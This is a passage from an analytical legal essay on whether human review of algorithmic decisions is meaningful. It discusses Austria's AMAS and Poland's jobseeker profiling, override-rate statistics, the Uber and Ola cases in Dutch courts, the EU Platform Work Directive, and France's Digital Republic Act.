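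The monitoring is the only control that would cover every caseworker's decisions, including those no jobseeker objected to. It was meant to let managers step in if caseworkers routinely accepted the computed result. But PPC Land's account of the ruling gives no figure for how often caseworkers changed that result during the test phase.

The data protection authority pointed to expert reports on automation bias. The court answered that there were "no indications" that caseworkers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. The court thus held the lack of evidence against the authority, although the employment service was in a much better position to say how its caseworkers had used the system.

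In the court's defence, it had to judge a system that had never become compulsory. A service could hardly introduce any tool if it first had to prove how staff behave when using it. A pilot could provide that evidence, and there had been one. But the ban also covered storing the data, and the service's head, Johannes Kopf, said that it had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Any pilot statistics on how often caseworkers changed a jobseeker's group may also have been deleted.

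The Supreme Administrative Court had asked how much weight other factors would carry. The 2025 ruling, as reported, mostly addresses instead whether caseworkers had the power and knowledge to disagree with the result. This is closer to the Working Party's test than to SCHUFA's. The two tests differ because a caseworker can have full power to change a result and still follow it in nearly every case.

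The Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) could still bring an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The contents list of the authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), includes neither the ruling nor an appeal, which is weak evidence that the dispute ended there.

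Eurofound thought the decision supported the continued use of AMAS, but Kopf ruled out reviving the system because too much time had passed and one would now probably use AI instead of its regression calculations. He said almost all of the investment of about €2.5 million was lost.

### Poland's three profiles

Poland ran a similar scheme. From 2014 to 2019, every public employment office there had to profile unemployed people, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. The system sorted them into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for.

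Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, describe the profiling system as a decision-support system that advised caseworkers. Before the reform, about 90% of unemployed people belonged to a group with priority for support, but fewer than 13% received any in 2011. The law thus left the choice of who got the few places largely to staff, and profiling narrowed that choice.

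Part of the data came from an interview that a caseworker conducted at a computer. The German research institute HIIG reports that the questions sounded open but had fixed answers, with 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. The algorithm put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third had less chance of receiving help, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed there, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

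The fixed answers gave caseworkers a way to influence the outcome before the system calculated a score. If a woman says that she cannot find childcare and that the bus no longer stops in her village, someone has to choose which of the 22 answers describes her main obstacle. A caseworker who knows how the scoring works could choose the answer that produces the better profile. The records would show no override, even though a human had changed the result.

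In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Caseworkers in those offices who left a computed profile in place did not necessarily agree with it. They may have been short of time or unwilling to explain an exception to a manager.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur also compared the algorithm with the law behind it and found differences that went well beyond what coding a statute requires. They attribute these largely to the labour ministry and the employment administration, not to programmers. A caseworker who reviews one person's profile can correct a mistake about that person, but cannot notice, let alone reverse, a policy choice that officials built into everyone's profile.

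Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly because parliament had not itself specified in a statute which data the profiling could use. The Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that the scheme violated data protection standards, and a later government withdrew it. The scheme did not end because of how much caseworkers really decided.

### What an override rate can prove

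The override rate is the share of cases in which a person departs from the system's output. It is the most obvious statistic to ask for. It is easy to collect and, unlike a training manual, describes what people do. But no particular rate shows that human involvement is meaningful, because people who rarely depart from the output may be deferring to it or may agree with it.

Suppose the software puts 1,000 jobseekers in the low group at each of two offices, and caseworkers at each office move 20 of them up, an override rate of 2%. Another 80 at each office told their caseworker something relevant that was missing from the software's data, such as a new qualification, but stayed in the low group. The remaining 900 had nothing to add. Two years later, the offices check who found at least six months' work.

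| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| In the low group according to the software | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Moved up by a caseworker | 20 | 20 |
| Left in the low group despite relevant new information | 80 | 80 |
| Of these 80, found work | 16 (20%) | 48 (60%) |
| Left in the low group with no new information | 900 | 900 |
| Of these 900, found work | 180 (20%) | 180 (20%) |

In Office A, the 80 jobseekers did no better than everyone else, so the caseworkers were probably right that the new information made little difference. In Office B, the caseworkers heard information that should have changed their minds, and most of the 80 found work despite the low prediction. Both offices have the same override rate, but the caseworkers seem to have agreed with the software in Office A and deferred to it in Office B.

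Checking the software's accuracy would not reveal the problem either. Of the 980 people left in Office B's low group, 228 (about 23%) found work. This is still below the 25% cut-off, so the predictions look accurate on average.

Even these outcomes need careful interpretation, because a person's group affects the support they receive. If some of Office A's 80 would have found work after a specialist course that was closed to the low group, their low scores look correct only because they were denied the course. To tell whether a low score predicted unemployment or helped cause it, the service would have to compare similar people who received different support, ideally assigned at random.

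A high override rate also proves little. Caseworkers might override mostly for people they like, or change accurate predictions as often as inaccurate ones. If managers step in when the rate is too low, as the Austrian service planned to do, the easiest way for a busy caseworker to avoid attention is to change a few borderline cases each month.

A near-zero override rate can still be informative if the software is known to lack important facts. AMAS ignored debts, housing, motivation and most details of a person's education. If caseworkers had interviewed 10,000 people and never found that any of these facts justified a different result, the most likely explanation would be that they were not really looking. A regulator could reasonably ask the service to explain such a rate, and then read a sample of files in which the jobseeker had mentioned something the software did not take into account.

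A court that followed the Supreme Administrative Court's reasoning could find that the score was decisive at Office A, even if outcomes were good and caseworkers considered every case properly, because the score matched the final group in 98% of cases. The low group's prediction covers two years, so a jobseeker who challenges a decision when it is made will not yet have outcomes to cite and will have to rely on the override rate and any reasons the caseworker wrote down.

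## Uber and Ola drivers: nominal review, and the EU directive that followed

In the Netherlands, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court over systems already in daily use, unlike the one the Austrian courts judged, which had never become compulsory. Some of the drivers had lost their accounts and the income from them. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions to close those accounts. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but a higher court rejected it for three of four drivers in 2023. The EU has since adopted a directive that gives platform workers many of the same rights whether or not a human reviewer really made the decision.

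### What the software did, and who checked it

Software makes or prepares many decisions about a driver's working day. WageIndicator, which tracks pay and labour law, lists three of Uber's systems in its case summary *April 2023*: "batched matching" of drivers with passengers, "upfront pricing", and the calculation of drivers' average ratings. Ola kept a fraud probability score and an earnings profile on its drivers. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), Ola could also suspend drivers and deduct penalties from their pay.

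A company could hardly have a person check every ride offer, but fraud accusations are rarer and more serious, and Uber said that people decided those. According to *Uber judgment*, an article by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software flagged suspicious behaviour and two members of a risk team then looked into it. They relied on internal protocols and their own experience, and Uber deactivated a driver's account only if both agreed, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by the law firm De Clercq.

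In principle this is a strong safeguard, because either employee can save the account by disagreeing, but its value depends on what the two of them look at. Suppose a closed bridge forces a driver to take a longer route for a week, and the software flags the trips as detours made to raise the fare. If both reviewers see only the route and the price, both will probably agree with the software, although either could have learned about the bridge by phoning the driver.

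### The district court accepts Uber's description

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on three cases in March 2021. In one, four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud argued that their deactivations were solely automated. Uber described its risk team, and the court found the human involvement meaningful. The court accepted Uber's account because the drivers had not contested it (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). But the drivers could not see the team's work, so they probably had no evidence to contest the account with.

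The second case concerned Uber's ride matching, and the drivers lost on the other condition of Article 22. The court accepted that matching had some influence on them, but found that it did not affect them significantly.

In the third case, the court required Ola to explain to drivers the logic of a fully automated decision, which no Dutch court had done before. Uber did not have to explain to the four drivers why it had ended their work on its app, because it had described a human review.

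The following month, the court ordered Uber to reinstate other drivers, who had received no further explanation and no chance to appeal, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). This was a default judgment, so it offers little guidance on how a court should weigh evidence of human review.

### Why the appeal court found the review symbolic

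The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on all three March cases on April 4, 2023. Uber argued that at least one member of its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each fraud signal. According to WageIndicator's summary, the court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

According to that summary, Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and never heard their side before it deactivated them. The court also had no examples or figures showing that the risk team had spoken to drivers after a warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

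Neither fact proves that the reviewers gave these cases no thought. The Article 29 Working Party's test does not require a conversation, and two careful employees with location data and payment records might reach a sound conclusion without one. But Uber had the team's records. If the reviewers had regularly cleared drivers flagged by the software, Uber could have said how often, which would have been good evidence that the review was more than nominal.

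The Dutch appeal court counted the missing evidence against the company, which should have had it, whereas in the 2025 Austrian ruling it counted against the regulator. The Dutch approach seems better where a system is already in use, because by then the company has records it can produce.

BDK Advokati reports that the finding covered the first, second and fourth drivers but not the third. Uber said that its team investigated every case, so a general description of the procedure was evidently not enough to decide all four, and a court has to examine what happened to each driver.

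The appeal court also took a wider view of which decisions matter. It ordered Uber to disclose how it uses automated decision-making and profiling to allocate work, and Ola to disclose how it used earnings profiles and fraud probability scores in allocating work and fares, according to a press release from Worker Info Exchange, a group that supported the drivers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* reproduces the release. A system that steadily gives a driver worse ride offers can reduce their income over a year, even if each offer is worth little.

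WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is now trying to prove that this happened. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of its collective claim, alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates rides by unlawful solely automated decisions. The foundation's economic consultants provisionally estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are a claimant's figures, and the drivers may not be typical because the data came from access requests.

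### What the drivers obtained

The four drivers had asked Uber for information, and the appeal court ordered the company to give those who won enough of it to understand why they had lost their accounts. This included the factors behind the decision and their weights at an aggregate level, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by ADCU, a British drivers' union. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) notes that the court did not let Uber use trade secrets as grounds for withholding information relevant to the explanation.

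Uber had two months to comply, but in October 2023 the district court found that it had not done so for two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. Uber had again argued that it needed to protect trade secrets and that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

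The drivers also faced a circular problem. They wanted to know how Uber had reached its decision so that they could challenge it, but to be sure of getting an explanation, they first had to show that nobody at Uber had meaningfully reviewed the decision. This is because scholars dispute whether the right to an explanation covers AI-assisted decisions, as Metikoš (2023) notes in a commentary on the rulings.

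The company holds the best evidence of whether a review was meaningful: how long reviewers spend on each case, what they see on screen, and how often they reject a flag. A driver has little more than the notice. Drivers who compare their experiences may find that they all received the same wording and that nobody asked them any questions. That would suggest a token review, but a careful team might also use a standard letter.

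### What the regulator found

A regulator can demand the company's records. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of Uber drivers, who eventually numbered 171. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for not telling drivers enough about automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The practices dated from 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped them and has appealed.

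The authority's case was simpler than the one before the appeal court. It concerned temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The authority found that no one had reviewed these decisions, so it did not have to show that a reviewer had done too little. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to the "complete absence of human intervention" in them.

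Uber disputes part of this. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says it has never automated a permanent deactivation and that its fraud suspensions were usually brief. Six years after the complaint, the two sides still disagree about whether a person took some of the decisions, even though the regulator could investigate inside the company.

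### A trigger that covers "supported" decisions

The EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*), adopted in October 2024, avoids much of this argument by defining automated decision-making systems as those that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting people who work through a platform. Uber's fraud software fits that definition even if the Kraków team reviewed every case carefully. Most of the directive's rules on algorithms apply to self-employed people as well as employees.

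The directive still requires a significant effect, but it lists decisions that meet this condition, including decisions on access to work, earnings, the price of individual assignments, working time, promotion and account suspension. This largely settles the question on which the two Amsterdam courts differed, since ride matching affects access to work.

The table shows which duties apply when software only supports a decision.

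| Duty | Decisions concerned | Does it cover supported decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Not to use certain data, such as emotional state or private conversations (Article 7) | Any that affect the person in any manner | Yes |
| To assess the risks to data protection and ask workers for their views (Article 8) | All that the systems take or support | Yes |
| To disclose the data used, the main parameters and their relative importance (Article 9) | Significant ones | Yes |
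| To disclose which categories of decision involve software (Article 9) | Any that affect the person in any manner | Yes |
| To evaluate the effects at least every two years, with staff who can override the system (Article 10) | Individual decisions | Yes |
| To explain a decision and provide a contact person (Article 11) | Any that an automated decision-making system takes or supports | Yes |
| To give written reasons (Article 11) | Blocking an account, refusing payment, changing contractual status and similar | Yes |
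| To review a decision on request | Those the person finds badly explained or thinks infringe their rights | Yes |
| To have a human take the decision (Article 10(5)) | Restricting or ending an account or contract, or anything equally harmful | No, because a supported decision already complies |

If Uber deactivated the driver who avoided the closed bridge, the driver would receive written reasons no later than the day the decision took effect. The driver could discuss the case with a contact person with the necessary training and authority, mention the bridge, and ask for a review. According to the directive's recitals, the platform must then give a substantiated reply within two weeks. None of these steps would require the driver to show what the two employees had done.

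Platforms must also give the impact assessment to workers' representatives. If it records how far humans take part in decisions, as the Article 29 Working Party recommended, a union could use it to check what a platform later tells a court about its reviewers.

The rule that a human must take the most harmful decisions is stricter than Article 22, because it has none of that article's exceptions. It may also cover more than deactivation, because the directive's recitals describe restricting an account as any limit on someone's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. A driver could argue that a system restricts their account if it sharply cuts the rides it offers them after a run of low ratings, and that a human should have made that decision. Ordinary matching and pricing can probably remain automatic, subject to Article 22.

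But this rule also brings back the problem of nominal review, since it says only that the decision "shall be taken by a human being". The staff who oversee the systems must have the competence and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. The directive does not clearly extend those guarantees to the employee who approves a deactivation. If that employee confirms every flag unread, a court would probably hold that no human had taken the decision, but someone would first have to prove that the flags went unread. Under the directive, though, the driver would already have written reasons and a contact person to question.

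### Objections and replies

Uber's arguments in the Dutch cases are also the obvious objections to the directive. One is the need for secrecy. The directive requires platforms to disclose the main parameters and their relative importance, not the code, but a fraud system may still work less well once dishonest drivers know what it checks for. That objection is fair, and Article 9 makes no exception for it. The harm will depend on how detailed the disclosure is. Telling drivers that repeated detours count against them reveals little, while publishing the exact number that triggers a flag would help dishonest drivers stay just below it.

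Requiring a person to decide on every suspension also causes delay, and a dishonest driver can keep working until someone reads the file. But suspending drivers without review risks blocking honest ones. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. Both writers work for Human Rights Watch, which ran the survey and campaigns for the directive, and error rates in Europe may differ. Still, even a much lower error rate would justify having a person review each suspension before it takes effect.

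Cost is a weak objection to having a person review permanent deactivations properly. Uber told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate, in part because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is two or three a week, and a company of Uber's size can afford to have someone read that many files carefully.

A platform could also object that "supported" covers nearly everything it does, so it might have to explain thousands of ride offers a day. The directive limits this burden because, for most decisions, the worker has to ask for an explanation, and it can be oral. The recitals also mention explaining "a set of decisions", so a driver could ask about a month of poor offers and get one answer.

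Governments also hesitated, but mainly over another part of the directive, which presumes that platform workers are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them. According to European Sources Online, their representatives declined to endorse negotiated texts in December 2023 and February 2024, then approved the February text in March. *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026) recounts that no government opposed the directive in the final vote in October and that only Germany abstained, because its coalition was split.

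### The deadline of December 2, 2026

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian news report, says that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had partly complied. About ten other countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published work plans. France was still drafting its law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

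The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for this kind of delay, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late. Such fines do little for workers in the meantime, because a directive binds governments, and a person cannot normally enforce it against a private company until national law gives it effect. A delivery rider in Berlin who loses an account over a fraud flag must still rely on Article 22, and may have to argue, as the drivers in Amsterdam did, that the people who reviewed the case did not really decide it.

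## France's Digital Republic Act: what it requires

Eight years before the Platform Work Directive, France's Digital Republic Act (*loi pour une République numérique*, Law 2016-1321 of October 7, 2016) gave people the right to know that an algorithm contributed to a public body's decision about them, and to ask how. These rights also cover decisions that software only supports. The Act added them to the code on relations between the public and the administration, which governs how French public bodies deal with people.

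### A trigger without "solely"

The right is in Article L.311-3-1 of the code and applies to "an individual decision taken on the basis of algorithmic processing". This wording doesn't include the limit in the French version of Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based *exclusivement* ("exclusively") on automated processing.

The French government accepted that this makes the article wider than the GDPR, in the explanatory note to *Amendement no 10* (2018), an amendment to a later bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has described the article as covering decisions based "in whole or in part" on an algorithm, according to a study of French case law by Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025).

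The article does not require a significant effect either, although most administrative decisions have a legal effect anyway. The algorithm does not have to profile anyone or use personal data. The French state's guidance, data.gouv.fr's *Les algorithmes publics*, points out that decisions about companies and associations also count. "Algorithmic" is a broad term too. Lanna (2026), in *France*, cites an official definition that amounts to any series of computer operations on data aimed at a result. A simple formula that calculates a student grant from the parents' income would qualify.

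The same council refused housing benefit to both people, but Article 22 protects only the one whose file no official opened. If the council were French, both would have a right to the notice and the explanation.

The phrase "on the basis of" still needs interpretation. If an official refuses a claim partly because of a score, the score is clearly part of the basis. It is less clear whether it is when the score only selects the file for a check and an official then finds a mistake in it. The text does not settle this, and French courts have had to decide it in disputes over benefit checks.

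### The duties

| Duty | Articles of the code | What the public body must do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | L.311-3-1 and R.311-3-1-1 | State on the decision that an algorithm contributed to it |
| Explanation | L.311-3-1 and R.311-3-1-2 | Explain the algorithm's part in the decision if the person asks |
| Publication | L.312-1-3 | Publish the rules of its main decision-making algorithms online |
| Source code | L.300-2 | Treat the program's code as an administrative document that people can request |

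The Senate added the notice to the bill against the government's wishes. According to Ducros and colleagues, the government wanted to trust public bodies to decide when to tell people about an algorithm. The Senate reasoned that people who do not know about an algorithm will not ask about it, so without the notice the right to an explanation would have remained "virtual".

The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), which took effect on September 1, 2017, sets out the details. The notice must state the algorithm's purpose and the right to an explanation. It must also say how to request an explanation and how to complain to the CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents. If the public body does not answer within a month, its silence counts as a refusal.

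Public bodies must publish the rules behind their algorithms even if no one asks for them. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the duty covers the "main" algorithms that a body uses as a basis for individual decisions. Bodies with fewer than 50 staff are exempt. A journalist or a welfare charity can use the published rules to examine a system before it has affected anyone they know, but a particular person cannot learn from them what happened in their own case.

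### The four parts of the explanation

The decree lists four things that the public body must communicate, in an intelligible form.

Under the French decree, the explanation must give "the degree and the mode" of the algorithm's contribution to the decision. The degree is how much the output counted, and the mode is how it was used, for instance as a recommendation, a ranking or a default that an official could change. The credit agency SCHUFA and Uber both disputed in court how much their algorithms' output counted, because the claimants' rights depended on it. The French decree entitles the person to an explanation regardless of how much the output counted.

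The Act also requires disclosure of the data and their sources. The sources matter because mistakes often begin in another organisation's records, and if someone corrects only the copy, the same mistake may reappear in the next decision.

The body must also give the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, "applied to the situation" of the person. A parameter is a factor such as age or income, and its weighting is how much it affects the result. An applicant should learn what income the system recorded for them and what difference it made, not just that the system considers income and rent.

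Finally, the body must describe the operations the algorithm carried out, such as adding up points, comparing the total with a cut-off or ranking people. Two systems with the same data and weights can treat someone differently if one uses a fixed cut-off and the other selects the highest 5% each month.

### A letter to the family

Suppose a French authority used a much simplified version of Allegheny's tool for the teacher's call about the nine-year-old boy and his two-year-old sister. The report scores 18, and a supervisor reads it and sends an investigator. A French authority might argue that opening an investigation is only a preparatory step and not yet an individual decision. If it is a decision, the letter announcing it would need a notice along these lines:

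> We used an algorithm to help us choose which reports to investigate. It estimates the risk that a child will be placed outside the home. You have the right to know the rules of this algorithm and how we applied it to your family. To find out, write to the address above. If we refuse or do not reply within a month, you can complain to the CADA.

If the mother asks, she might receive this:

> 1. **The algorithm's contribution.** The algorithm gave the report about your family a score of 18 out of 20. When a score is 18 or more, our software proposes an investigation, which a supervisor can reject. A supervisor read the report, saw the score and decided to investigate.
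>
> 2. **Data and sources.** We used the report we received, our own records of earlier reports, your children's dates of birth from the civil register, and prison records.
>
> 3. **Parameters and weighting.** Your daughter had the highest total in your household, 170 points: 40 because she is under three, 60 for two earlier reports about your family (30 each), 20 for her brother's missed school days, and 50 because an adult in the household has been in prison in the past five years.
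>
> 4. **Operations.** The algorithm added up the points for each child and converted each total to a score from 1 to 20, using the attached scale. The highest of these scores became the report's score.

If nobody in the household has been in prison, the mother can see the mistake at once and learn from the letter which records to have corrected. She can also work out that her daughter's total would have been 120 without the 50 points. If the attached scale converts 120 points to a 14, the software would not have proposed an investigation without the mistake.

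This does not prove that the family would have avoided one. A supervisor who had read about the mother's drinking might also have sent someone at a score of 14. But the mother now has a specific argument to put to the authority. Under the GDPR, she could have been sure of getting this explanation only if the decision had been solely automated.

The letter gives the least information about the supervisor. It says that a person considered the report, as Uber said of its risk team, but not how carefully. The decree does not require the authority to say how often supervisors reject the software's proposals, although this would help show the "degree" of the software's contribution.

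### What the Act adds to the GDPR, and what it leaves out

Edwards and Veale saw two advantages in the French right over the GDPR. It covers decision support, and its duty to disclose weights seems to require an explanation of the particular decision, whereas some lawyers read the GDPR as requiring only a general account of the system.

This second advantage has shrunk since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment of 2025. But that ruling concerns automated decisions under Article 22, so the French rule still offers more to someone whose file an official has properly considered.

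The right applies only to administrative decisions. Edwards and Veale found this understandable, because people have long expected democratic governments to be open about how they work, while companies rarely have to disclose their secrets. They also thought governments made few discretionary decisions with algorithms compared with the growing amount of profiling by companies. That is one reason the Act was politically feasible, but it also means the Act leaves out the sector where the need may be greatest.

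French law gives people a similar right against private controllers, but it covers a narrower set of decisions. An amendment to the 2018 data protection bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, proposed that controllers relying on the contract or consent exception to Article 22 be required to disclose the rules of their processing on request. This became law, but a controller needs one of those exceptions only if its decision is solely automated. If a French bank's underwriter reads the file and refuses the loan, neither this rule nor the Digital Republic Act entitles the applicant to an explanation.

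The Act also makes exceptions for secrets listed in Article L.311-5 of the code, including national defence, public security and the investigation of offences. An agency could invoke the last of these for a fraud score. The exceptions apply to the notice as well as the explanation, so a person may never learn that an algorithm was used.

Weights may not mean much in a complex model. The letter to the family is easy to read because it just adds up four factors. The 2019 version of Allegheny's tool had 126 variables, and a list of 126 weights would technically answer the mother's request without helping her much. In many machine-learning models, a factor has no fixed weight because its effect depends on the other factors. Edwards and Veale note that researchers can often estimate which factors mattered in cases close to one person's, even when the whole model is too complicated to describe.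 But they expected courts not to order disclosure of weights if the inputs meant nothing recognisable to a person, or if adding an explanation to an old system wasn't feasible. A language model that reads a case file and recommends a decision has billions of weights, none of which represents a recognisable factor such as a missed school day.

The Act also does not require a human to decide anything. When asked to confirm that human involvement must be real and not just formal, the government replied, in another answer published by the Assemblée nationale, that the Act was based on transparency. The mother can therefore find out that a supervisor approved the software's proposal, but the Act itself does not require the supervisor to have considered the proposal before approving it.

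### The older rule for courts

Long before 2016, France restricted some decisions that were not solely automated. Under its 1978 data protection law, to which Bygrave traced the European rule on automated decisions, a court ruling that assessed someone's behaviour could not be based on automated processing that profiled their personality. For administrative and private decisions of that kind, the ban applied only if such processing was the sole basis.

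The 1978 rule prohibits judges from relying on a profile even if they also consider other evidence. A French judge who based a sentence partly on an advisory risk score, like those ProPublica investigated in the United States, would break it. The rule is stricter than the Digital Republic Act, which lets officials use a score if they disclose it. But the 1978 rule covers only courts and only processing that evaluates someone's personality, so a judge can still use software to search case law or calculate interest.

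The 2018 reform kept the rule, though parliament argued about its wording. The Senate proposed banning court decisions based on profiling. According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, this would prohibit less, and so protect people less, than the version the lower house had first adopted.

The 1978 law also contained an early right to an explanation. Its original Article 3 let people "know and contest" the information and reasoning used in automated processing when someone relied on the results against them. The right applied to companies as well as public bodies, and the decision did not have to be solely automated. Ducros and colleagues say that it fell almost entirely out of use around 1990, and that the data protection authority, the CNIL, played a major part in this. Its disuse suggests that a broadly worded right achieves little without enforcement. The 2016 Act partly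 restored the right, but only against public bodies.

### Decisions by algorithm alone

In 2018 France adapted its data protection law to the GDPR, which lets member states authorise solely automated decisions by statute. France used this option to let public bodies make individual decisions based on an algorithm alone.

The Senate had wanted a narrower exception, under which software could decide alone only if it strictly applied legal rules to facts established in another way (Sénat, 2022). Software could have calculated a grant from a confirmed income, for example, but it could not have judged whether an applicant was likely to be lying. Parliament passed the wider version, and a group of senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which can review statutes before they take effect.

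The senators argued that public bodies would give up their duty to assess each person's situation. They were especially concerned about self-learning algorithms, which can change their own rules, because an agency might not know which rules had produced a decision.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law. The Council reasoned that the algorithm would only apply rules and criteria that the controller had defined in advance, so the agency would not be handing over its power to make rules. It also relied on three conditions in the legislation:

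- The decision must carry the notice required by Article L.311-3-1, and the person must be able to obtain the algorithm's main characteristics. If a protected secret prevents the agency from disclosing how the algorithm works, the agency may not use it as the only basis for a decision.
- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely exclusively on the algorithm when it answers. If the case then goes to court, the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
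- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The Council then held that the controller of a self-learning system must understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it was applied to the person. An agency therefore may not let an algorithm decide alone if the algorithm can revise its own rules "without the control and the approval of the data controller" (translation by the French lawyer Marolleau, 2018).

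This does not ban machine learning, because a trained model usually does not revise its rules while in use. Engineers train it on past cases and then fix it, so that it applies the same calculation to everyone until they release a new version, and an agency can test each version before approving it. The duty to explain may be the greater obstacle. An agency might control every update to a neural network and still be unable to tell a family, in detail and in plain language, why it received a particular result. The Dutch data protection authority reached a similar conclusion about selection tools whose criteria nobody can properly test.

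### Where the threshold comes back

The 2018 law also dealt with the penalty for leaving out the notice, which the Digital Republic Act had not specified. According to Ducros and colleagues, the Senate's law committee had noticed that public bodies were reluctant to comply, and it proposed amending Article L.311-3-1 to make any decision without the notice void. This would have covered every decision to which an algorithm had contributed.

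The government accepted that a decision should be void if it lacked the notice, but moved this penalty to the data protection law's article on solely automated decisions, now Article 47. It reasoned that the notice is an essential safeguard only when an algorithm decides alone. The Assemblée nationale adopted the government's amendment in April 2018, and the penalty took effect on July 1, 2020.

The distinction between solely automated and AI-assisted decisions therefore matters in France too, although both kinds require a notice.

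| | An official decides with the algorithm's help | The algorithm decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on the decision | Required | Required |
| Decision expressly void without the notice | No | Yes |
| Explanation on request | Yes | Yes |
| If a protected secret prevents an explanation | The agency may withhold it and keep using the algorithm | The agency may not let the algorithm decide alone |
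| Sensitive data | Allowed under the ordinary rules | Prohibited |
| System that revises its own rules | No specific rule | Only if the controller checks and approves the changes |

An agency with a secret fraud model, for example, can keep using it if an official makes the final decision. Like Article 22, this gives agencies an incentive to add a person to the process, even if that person contributes little.

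French administrative courts may still be able to annul an AI-assisted decision for lacking the required notice, even though the law does not mention nullity for such decisions. They can annul a decision for a serious enough formal defect, such as a missing signature or inadequate reasons. Ducros and colleagues argue that without the notice, people cannot find out how the algorithm worked, and so cannot learn the real reasons for the decision. They concede that the comparison with inadequate reasons is imperfect, because an agency must give its reasons without being asked but has to explain an algorithm only on request. In 2022, a court in Cergy-Pontoise annulled a decision because the notice was missing, even though an official had investigated the case. Other courts have mostly rejected the argument.

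The government's position is defensible. Nullity is a severe penalty for leaving out a sentence, especially if the decision was correct and an official had properly considered it. If a tax office forgot the notice on a million accurate bills, voiding them would help only people who wanted to delay paying. But without any penalty, an agency that omits the notice risks very little, and the people affected are unlikely to complain because they do not know about the algorithm.

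### The Act as a model

The best reason for other countries to copy the Act is that it gives people a right to information without first settling what part a human played in the decision. Uber's drivers had to win a dispute over the human's role before they could be sure of an explanation, but under the French rule it should be enough that the algorithm contributed. Staff who use a score well have no reason to hide it, and the Colorado trial suggests a score can affect decisions even when staff do not simply follow it.

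The burden on agencies should also be modest. The notice can be a standard paragraph, and an agency writes an explanation only when someone asks. A system that produces a score can usually record the data and points behind it at the same time. This is harder with old software and complex models, but an agency that cannot explain a score should hesitate to use it against anyone.

Many people will probably ignore a notice that appears on every tax bill and grant letter, as they ignore privacy policies. A narrower rule could require the notice only for decisions that go against someone. That would make the notice more noticeable, but it would not reach people who receive less than they should have and do not realise it.

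Another concern is that national rules like this one leave Europeans with unequal rights. A family in Lille has a right to an explanation that a family across the border in Belgium may not have. Castets-Renard (2019), in *Accountability of Algorithms in the GDPR and Beyond*, criticises the GDPR for giving member states so much freedom that it fails to create a single standard of algorithmic transparency. These unequal rights are a stronger argument for adopting the wider trigger across the EU, as the Platform Work Directive has done for one group of workers, than for France to give it up.

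A country that copied the Act would need a penalty that agencies take seriously but that does not void correct decisions. It could, for instance, give people more time to appeal if the notice is missing. French law already does something similar when a decision omits the procedure and deadline for challenging it in court.

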